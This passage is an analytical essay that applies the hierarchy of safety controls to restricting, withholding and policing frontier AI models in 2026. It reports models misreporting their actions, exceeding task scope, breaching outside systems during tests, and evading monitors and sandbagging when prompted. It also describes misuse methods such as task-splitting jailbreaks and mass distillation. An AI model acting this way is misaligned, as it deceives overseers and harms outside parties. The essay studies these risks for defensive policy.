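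Both arguments are partly right, because a restriction on access combines a decision with a barrier. Deciding whom to admit is an administrative control. The barrier can range from an isolated network to a sentence in a contract, and its class in the hierarchy depends on what would happen if someone tried to use the model without permission.

| Restriction | What stops a person without permission | Nearest class |
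|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps the weights on secured computers | Network isolation, encryption and locked buildings | Isolation, an engineering control |
| A service accepts only approved accounts | The login stops strangers, but approved users have to protect their credentials | Engineering for strangers, administrative for approved users |
| A rule says which employees may use an internal model | Only the employees' compliance, unless software enforces the rule | Administrative |
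| The developer sends the weights to approved researchers | The researchers' promise not to share them | Administrative |

When a company says it won't release a model, the class of the restriction depends on how the weights are secured. If any employee can copy them to a laptop, the public is relying on the employees' good behaviour, whereas keeping them on an isolated system that they can't leave without several people's approval gives protection much closer to that of a locked store.

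The distinction between engineering and administrative controls also applies when a company restricts its own staff's access to a model. OpenAI describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation that takes place before staff may use a model. This is an engineering control if software withholds the model until it passes, but an administrative control if a manager has to remember to wait for the result.

### Restricted models in 2026

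Hosted access can end abruptly. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only days after unveiling them, as Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. O'Brien explains that the US government had barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic took them offline for everyone, perhaps because it had no quick way to check each customer's nationality. Two weeks later, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

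The shutdown was nearly complete, but some early testers kept access to a preview version, including the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. The government's order and Anthropic's decisions about how to comply were administrative, but customers who lost access faced a technical barrier.

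OpenAI restricted part of what its Astra model could do. It had rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company still released it in September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme would get it first, followed within days by paying ChatGPT customers and software developers.

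OpenAI's Astra model allows different uses for different users. The general version reviews code for security flaws and writes patches, but refuses more advanced requests, such as building a demonstration attack, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A small group of testers can use Astra's advanced cyber capabilities. The model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

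These groups appear to use one model under different settings, so the release combines two classes of control. Trained refusals, classifiers and account checks, which are mostly engineering controls, restrict ordinary customers' access to the advanced capabilities. An approved tester has already passed many of these barriers, so OpenAI depends much more on having chosen the tester well and on the tester's employer.

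Anthropic also released one model in two forms with different safeguards, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The difference in protection therefore comes from the safeguards and from the decision about who gets which form. Giving a customer the wrong form would remove some of the protection, even though the model is the same.

OpenAI restricts access to GPT-6 Cyber differently. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as a cybersecurity model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. It is available only through Daybreak Red, an access tier for authorised work such as testing a client's defences by attacking them. A separate model lets a developer keep its most dangerous weights out of the service that everyone uses and give ordinary customers a less hazardous model, which is close to substitution. The benefit is limited in this case because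 OpenAI also rates Astra as Critical.

### How restricted access has failed

From the start, Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected partners, such as Apple, Amazon and Cisco, because it considered the model capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group of outsiders began using it on the day Anthropic announced it. They used the legitimate access of one member, who worked for a contractor, and information from another company's data leak.

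The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. According to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond the outside vendor's environment. By that account, nobody stole the weights, but the arrangement that relied on a contractor to guard access failed immediately. Anthropic also said it was investigating "a report" of the access, which suggests that it may not have learned of the access through its own monitoring.

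Failures of this kind become more likely as a programme grows. Suppose that 40 partner organisations each give 50 employees access, and that each of these 2,000 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing or sharing their credentials. If these events are independent, the probability of at least one leak in a year is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86.

With only 100 people, the probability of a leak would be about 10%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how adding partners raises the risk, even when every partner is trustworthy. A developer can reduce the risk by technical means, such as accepting logins only from registered devices. This moves part of the restriction from administrative controls to engineering controls.

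A leaked password is also a much smaller problem than a leaked model, because Anthropic could close the account but could not have recovered a copy of the weights.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights online for anyone to download. Meta had meant to restrict access, but it lost control of the weights once it shared them. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) observes that developers typically keep the most control over models they offer as hosted services and the least over those they release as weights.

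In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) places the critical boundary at the public release of a model's weights. After that, the developer loses the control that a hosted service gives, and people can change the model or pass it on without the developer knowing. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, the government's order in June could not have taken the model out of use.

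The order of decisions matters because a developer can run a model as a hosted service for a year and then publish the weights, but it can't retract the weights once they are published. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A developer that misjudges a model can correct the mistake while the model is only hosted, but has little recourse after publishing the weights.

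The irreversibility of publishing weights also has a benefit. Customers who built products on Fable 5 lost access to it within days, through no fault of their own. With published weights, they could have kept using the model regardless of what the developer or a government decided. They could also have adapted it and kept their data on their own computers.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for publishing its weights, set conditions for doing so in December 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control:

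- **Below the strongest open-weight model:** DeepSeek can publish the weights.
- **Equal to or above it:** publication requires further analysis, mitigation and approval.
- **At the global frontier:** DeepSeek won't publish without documented evidence that the model is safely below its "red lines".

DeepSeek will test models being considered for open release without its hosted service's safeguards, since anyone who downloads the weights could run them that way. Hosting a model and publishing its weights require separate approval, so the company could offer a model on its website and still withhold the weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that DeepSeek has not said it will withhold the weights of any particular model.

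The lowest tier compares a model with what people can already download. This is a reasonable measure of marginal risk, the danger a new model adds to what already exists. But if another developer publishes a more dangerous model, DeepSeek's reference point rises, and DeepSeek can publish a more dangerous model too. Small additions could then accumulate into a large risk that no single developer would have accepted. The policy is a promise that DeepSeek can revise, so it is an administrative control, although keeping an unpublished model on secured servers would be isolation.

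Other developers' published models limit what withholding can achieve. Zhang cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. The gap has been smaller in some areas. In OpenAI's August 2025 tests, its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on questions about the practical knowledge behind biological work. Keeping the closed model's weights secret therefore did little to keep that ability from the public. DeepSeek's policy could lengthen the delay if other publishers of leading models adopt similar rules.

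### What withholding release leaves in place

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to exceed the scope of its tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

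In ISO's terms, OpenAI avoided the risks of offering GPT-6.1 Astra to customers, but it did not eliminate the hazard. The company reportedly kept the base model, the pre-trained network from which it had made GPT-6.1 Astra, for further training. Jain said OpenAI's bar is particularly high for models it releases to users, which suggests that it may accept more risk from models it uses internally. That could be sensible, since employees know what they are testing. But a model that exceeds its authority can affect people outside the company even before it is released.

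The agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 were in a test environment that OpenAI believed was closed off, and no customer had asked for the attack. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. In this respect, the released products were better protected than the research environment.

In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Rai also mentions that an experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system's database. Withholding release could not have prevented any of these incidents.

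After Bhopal, limits on shipping methyl isocyanate protected people along the transport routes, but neighbours of the plant in Institute, West Virginia, still lived beside the storage tank. A developer that withholds a model likewise protects people from what customers might do with it, but still has to contain the model on its own premises.

Testing can be the most hazardous stage of a model's lifecycle, because researchers often remove safeguards to find out what the model can do. They may give it difficult tasks, powerful tools and many attempts. A developer may also keep using a withheld model heavily internally, for example to write the software for its successor.

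OpenAI responded partly with engineering controls, including the isolation and encryption described above. It also monitors everything its internal models do, including their written reasoning, but it reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When researchers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without detection and sometimes evade the monitors during sabotage tasks. These results come mostly from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that it would do so unprompted. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The evasion results are still a reason not to rely on monitoring alone to contain a withheld model.

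### How much misuse withholding prevents

Withholding a model or restricting access to it protects best against misuse by outsiders. A hosted service may have millions of users, and even a very reliable classifier will occasionally fail when enough people attack it. If only 200 vetted people can use the model, there are far fewer attempts, and the developer can investigate each suspicious one. If nobody outside the developer can use it, an outsider has to steal the weights or get help from an insider.

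OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, rated as high severity. The Indian Express reports that the model also helped to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of these flaws were previously unknown. If OpenAI had published the model's weights at the same time, attackers could have used it to look for the same flaws before anyone had fixed them.

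Restricted access gives defenders a head start. Mozilla has begun to release fixes, and OpenAI has sent the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. This helps even if rivals publish a similar model within a year, because users can install the patches in the meantime. Admitting defenders first also makes sense because, as Zhang points out, an attacker needs only one attack to succeed while a defender has to guard against all of them, and early polling of experts suggests AI may favour attackers in the short term.

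Keeping a model entirely in-house would protect against misuse better than vetted access does, but it would prevent much of this defensive work. Access for a small group of users seems the better compromise for a model whose main danger is cyberattacks by outsiders. But somebody has to choose the group, and Solaiman describes a tension between mitigating risks and concentrating power. In June 2026, two American companies kept access to a Mythos preview while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost it. A vendor may also never offer access to a volunteer who maintains an important piece of software. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* proposes that regulators, rather than developers, administer the access tiers, which could make the choice more accountable but would also give governments more power over it.

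The misuse that restrictions prevent is hard to compare with the accidents that happen despite them. The Hugging Face intrusion is documented, but nobody can count the attacks that would have happened if Astra's full capabilities had been open to everyone. The testing incidents show that developers need separate controls for internal use, but without that count they don't prove that internal use is the greater danger.

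Withholding a model prevents most criminal misuse for as long as the weights are secure. But if the developer fears that the model will act without authorisation, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, the developer's own research systems need at least as much protection as a customer's would.

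## Usage policies and the protection of people exposed

Most people who use a frontier model get access by opening an account and accepting a usage policy, without any vetting. Developers that publish weights attach similar terms in a licence. These terms matter most to people who never accepted them, such as the targets of scams or cyberattacks.

### What two policies and a licence contain

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs to its models, including the customers of other companies that build products on them. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. The first part of the policy prohibits activities such as designing weapons, looking for security flaws in a system without the owner's permission, and training another model on Claude's answers without authorisation. The second part covers high-risk uses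 such as medical advice, hiring and control of machinery. For advice and decisions, a qualified person must review the model's recommendation before anyone relies on it, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. The third part adds guidelines for particular products, such as chatbots that talk to the public.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are similar to Anthropic's. They forbid weapons development, fraud, malicious cyber activity and attempts to bypass OpenAI's safeguards. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with some government customers, and OpenAI may exempt particular partners for a stated use.

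Users run Meta's Llama 3.1 models themselves, under a 2024 licence whose acceptable use policy forbids military uses, espionage and the operation of critical infrastructure. Anyone who passes a model on must pass on the licence too. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model. But Meta has no account to close and no way of checking that the user has deleted anything.

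### How developers enforce the terms

OpenAI used to review some uses in advance. Until October 2022, software developers had to submit their applications for review and wait for approval. OpenAI ended the wait that month, and in November it also dropped registration and relied on automated and manual monitoring. In workplace terms, it replaced something like a permit-to-work system with supervision.

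Enforcement now starts at the account level. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in some countries, including China, and can require proof of identity when an account shows signs of abuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the next steps. Staff, outside partners and detection tools flag suspicious activity, and investigators work out what the user was doing and, if possible, identify the user. The company can warn users, slow their access, or suspend or close their accounts, and users can appeal.

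Legal action is the last resort. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) are a contract that provides for arbitration of disputes, but a contract is of little use against someone the company can't identify or reach. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it accused of using stolen customer credentials to enter its Azure OpenAI service and produce prohibited images. A court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, but Microsoft could not name any of the defendants until two months later. The four it then named lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

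### A rule for people who may want to break it

Without enforcement, a usage policy is purely an administrative control. The whole hazard remains because the model can still do everything it could do before the policy, so protection depends on every user's compliance.

A usage policy is weaker than a workplace rule in one respect. Staff who clean parts in benzene want to avoid the vapour, and their manager knows who they are and can dismiss them. A usage policy, like a classifier, also has to deal with people who intend to harm others, and who may be able to open another account the day after they are banned. Process engineers' rule of thumb that an operator misses one alarm in ten applies to operators who are trying to respond, and doesn't cover sabotage.

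A policy can therefore achieve high compliance and still leave much of the harm. Suppose that 1,000 careless users would each cause one unit of harm and ten determined attackers would each cause 100, for a total of 2,000 units. If the policy deters 90% of the careless users and one attacker, 901 of the 1,010 people comply, or 89%. But the harm falls only by half, to 1,000 units, and the nine remaining attackers cause 900 of them.

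### Documented breaches

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a cyber-espionage campaign by what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. The operators told the model it was running defensive tests for a security company, and split the attack into tasks that looked harmless individually. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. The training company AI CERTs notes that some researchers urge caution because there has been little independent validation. Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them, over about ten days, but the group had already attacked its targets.

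The method has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) found it among state services, criminals and lone activists.

The largest breaches by volume involve distillation by rival developers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies allegedly bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once and replaced each one Anthropic banned. OpenAI made a similar complaint to a committee of the US House of Representatives, according to Just Security. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported Anthropic's claims. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but it also objects on safety grounds,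 arguing that a copied model gains the original's abilities without its safeguards.

Banning the accounts did not end the practice. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges that it attributed to Alibaba. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

At its peak, the Alibaba campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from some 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. By a rough calculation, collecting 151 million exchanges at that rate would take about 25,000 accounts if each lasted a week, and about 176,000 if each lasted a day. Faster bans therefore make the campaign more expensive, but they stop it only when new accounts become too expensive or too hard to create.

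The best-known breach of an open-weight licence also had a military purpose. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. They had trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue and intended it for gathering intelligence and supporting decisions. Meta said that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy, but it could not take the model back. The breach came to light only because the researchers had described ChatBIT in a published paper.

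### What the numbers of banned accounts can't show

Anthropic (2025) reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024. The company reported banning more than ten times as many in the first half of 2026.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
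| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The increase could come from more misuse, better detection or more users. The grounds for a ban may also have changed. For early 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentions only violations of the usage policy, whereas from late 2025 Anthropic also lists its other terms and its regional restrictions. The later totals could therefore include people in unsupported countries who only wanted help with homework, as well as people who used the model for spying. The higher success rate of appeals suggests that Anthropic also banned more people by mistake, although only about one banned account in 30 led to an appeal.

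Serious cases are probably a very small part of the total. For one study of attackers' methods, Anthropic used 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its cyber rules. Even if it banned many times that number for the same reason, they would be a tiny fraction of a total in the millions.

All such figures omit the people who read the policy and decided not to attempt misuse, as well as the misuse that nobody noticed. A developer that bans 10,000 attackers may have caught nearly all attackers or only one in a hundred.

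Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake, and their method could help a little. If automated tools find 800 attackers, investigators working separately find 500, and 400 are on both lists, the estimated total is 800 × 500 / 400 = 1,000. Together the two methods have found 900, so about 100 remain undetected. But the estimate assumes the methods are independent. An attacker skilled enough to evade one will often evade the other, so the true number is likely to be higher.

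### What a policy adds to technical safeguards

The case for usage policies is stronger than these breaches suggest, because classifiers cannot detect some misuse. In April 2026, Anthropic found that a Chinese studio had used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on a network of dating apps. Over two weeks, these personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users, who believed they were talking to humans. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, and Claude answered in character in almost every one that Anthropic sampled. The fraud lay in how the studio presented and charged for the service. A rule against posing as a human covers this, and it gave Anthropic grounds to ban the accounts once investigators had seen the whole operation.

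Two researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins, work that could lead to painkillers or to weapons. Anthropic's classifier let most of it through by design, since it cannot tell what a user intends. Anthropic banned the accounts for evading its regional restrictions, so its terms gave it a reason to act when the content alone did not.

Policies probably also deter ordinary users, who could lose their accounts or jobs. A company's lawyers may forbid staff to use a model for screening job applicants without human review simply because the terms of use prohibit it. No published figures show how large this effect is.

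Another advantage is that a developer can change a policy without retraining a model. In principle this takes days, though recent changes took longer. OpenAI posted its current rules 30 days before they took effect. Anthropic described cyber misuse in a March 2025 report, and its policy update adding a section on such attacks took effect that September. The delay matters less because OpenAI also reserves the right to withhold access whenever it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect someone, so it can act before it has written a specific rule. A licence for published weights is harder to revise, since new terms usually apply to the next model and not to copies that people already have.

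### When enforcement becomes an engineering control

As with restrictions on access, the class of an enforced policy depends on what happens to a person who ignores it and how soon it happens.

| Measure | What happens to someone who ignores the rule | Nearest class |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with no enforcement | Nothing | Administrative |
| Licence on published weights | The model still runs; the developer may sue | Administrative |
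| Suspension after a review | The user loses the account, after using it for a time | Administrative |
| Automatic identity check | The account stops until the user passes | Engineering, except against good forgeries |
| Automatic block on a request | The user gets no answer | Engineering |

Suspension after a review is the hardest to place in the hierarchy. It enforces a rule, but only after a violation, like a supervisor dismissing a worker. In one case, criminals using Claude went from a single stolen developer token, a kind of digital key, to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. An investigator who read the alert the next morning could only have limited further damage. If software closed the account within seconds, suspension would work much more like a machine that stops when someone opens its guard.

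Anthropic says that triggering an automatic block does not by itself mean that a user has violated its usage policy. For example, a legitimate researcher can be blocked while following the rules. Violations can also go unblocked, as the dating-app studio's did.

Anthropic's experience with distillation gives some idea of how much engineering helps. Bans had only moved Alibaba's traffic to other accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) then estimated that new methods had cut the data harvested by 90 to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* explains that the company restricted how Claude's written reasoning could move between accounts, added a two-stage classifier, and capped or charged persistent abusers. The company also turned away significant revenue.

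The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times less of Claude's reasoning. This is early evidence from Anthropic itself, and it covers only the reasoning, so distillers may still collect many final answers. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the technical measures.

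Anthropic reports that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to extract cyber skills from Fable, gave up because of that model's stronger safeguards, and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model. Anthropic's usage policy was the same for Fable and Opus, so it can't explain why Zhipu gave up on Fable but not Opus.

A policy can also require someone else to install an engineering control. When customers connect Claude to machinery that could injure people, the policy requires the equipment, or a controller independent of the model, to enforce limits on things like speed and force. A robot arm with such a limit can't hit anyone hard, whatever command the model sends. The requirement is still an administrative control, because Anthropic depends on the customer to fit the limiter.

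### Measures in the hands of the people exposed

The lowest level of the hierarchy is protective equipment, which the person exposed has to wear. For AI, the closest counterparts are the measures people and organisations take to defend themselves against misuse of a model, such as installing software patches, screening orders for synthetic DNA and checking payments for fraud.

Research on managing AI risk has largely neglected these defences. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collected 831 measures from 13 documents and found that the documents focused on organisations that develop and deploy advanced AI. It concluded that what others can do, such as companies that buy AI and people subject to its use, is poorly understood.

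Antivirus software is much like protective equipment, since it stands between the user and the malware and has to be kept up to date. Unlike a respirator, though, it has to work against an opponent. Anthropic described a Russian espionage group that had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware, then rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it. Some of the group's programs also stopped security updates on the victim's computer.

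A patch is different because it removes the flaw. Once a hospital has fixed a flaw in its email server, nobody can use that flaw against it, and staff don't have to remember anything. For that one route of attack, patching is elimination, even though the model that found the flaw is as capable as before. But a patch doesn't protect a system until it is installed. Criminals look for unpatched systems, and AI lets them search faster.

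DNA screening fits the comparison with personal protective equipment least. Companies that make synthetic DNA compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check the customer's identity. The people at risk from an engineered virus don't operate this control and probably don't know it exists. Screening is a barrier between a design and the physical material, so it is closer to a locked chemical store than to a mask.

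DNA suppliers' screening of orders is not very reliable yet. In 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that they had ordered DNA fragments related to the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's knowledge, and that 36 had sent them. In 2025, a Microsoft-led team (Bruce Wittmann and colleagues) showed in *Science* that AI-designed variants of toxins could get past screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work, but it helps only with suppliers that use it.

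| Measure | Who operates it | What has to go right | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | The vendor and the system's owner | The owner installs it before an attack | Elimination of one flaw |
| Antivirus software | The computer's owner | It recognises malware that attackers keep changing | Protective equipment |
| DNA screening | The supplier | Suppliers screen every order and recognise disguised ones | Isolation |
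| Automatic hold on a suspicious payment | The bank | The bank's software spots the fraud | Engineering control |
| Checking a stranger's story | The intended victim | The victim becomes suspicious in time | Protective equipment |

Unlike controls on the developer's own models, these defences also work against models that the developer doesn't control, including rivals' models, stolen copies and published weights, and against attackers who use no AI at all. A bank, for example, can hold a suspicious payment without knowing which model wrote the message that prompted it. This differs from workplace safety, where respirators have no comparable advantage over ventilation.

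The share of attacks that the developer's safeguards prevent is the share of attackers who use its model multiplied by the fraction of those attackers the safeguards stop. Suppose the safeguards stop 95% of attackers who use the model, and patching by victims stops 60% of all attacks. If 30% of attackers use the model, the safeguards prevent 28.5% of attacks, less than half as many as patching does. The safeguards would prevent more than patching only if over about 63% of attackers used the model. If the two work independently, together they prevent about 71% of attacks (1 − 0.715 × 0.4). When attackers switch models, as Zhipu did, the safeguards prevent fewer attacks, while patching remains as effective as before.

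The usual reasons for putting protective equipment last apply only in part to AI, because no single organisation controls all the levels of the hierarchy. An employer can choose between removing a hazardous solvent and handing out masks because it controls both. An AI developer can decide not to train a model but can't install a hospital's patches. The hospital has no say in that training decision, so correcting its own software is the highest level of control it can reach.

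The objection that protective equipment puts the burden on the people exposed applies fully to AI. A large bank can pay for constant monitoring, while a small clinic may have nobody to install an update. Developers can take over some of the work, as OpenAI did when it sent proposed patches to the maintainers of Linux, but the clinic is still exposed until someone installs the patches.
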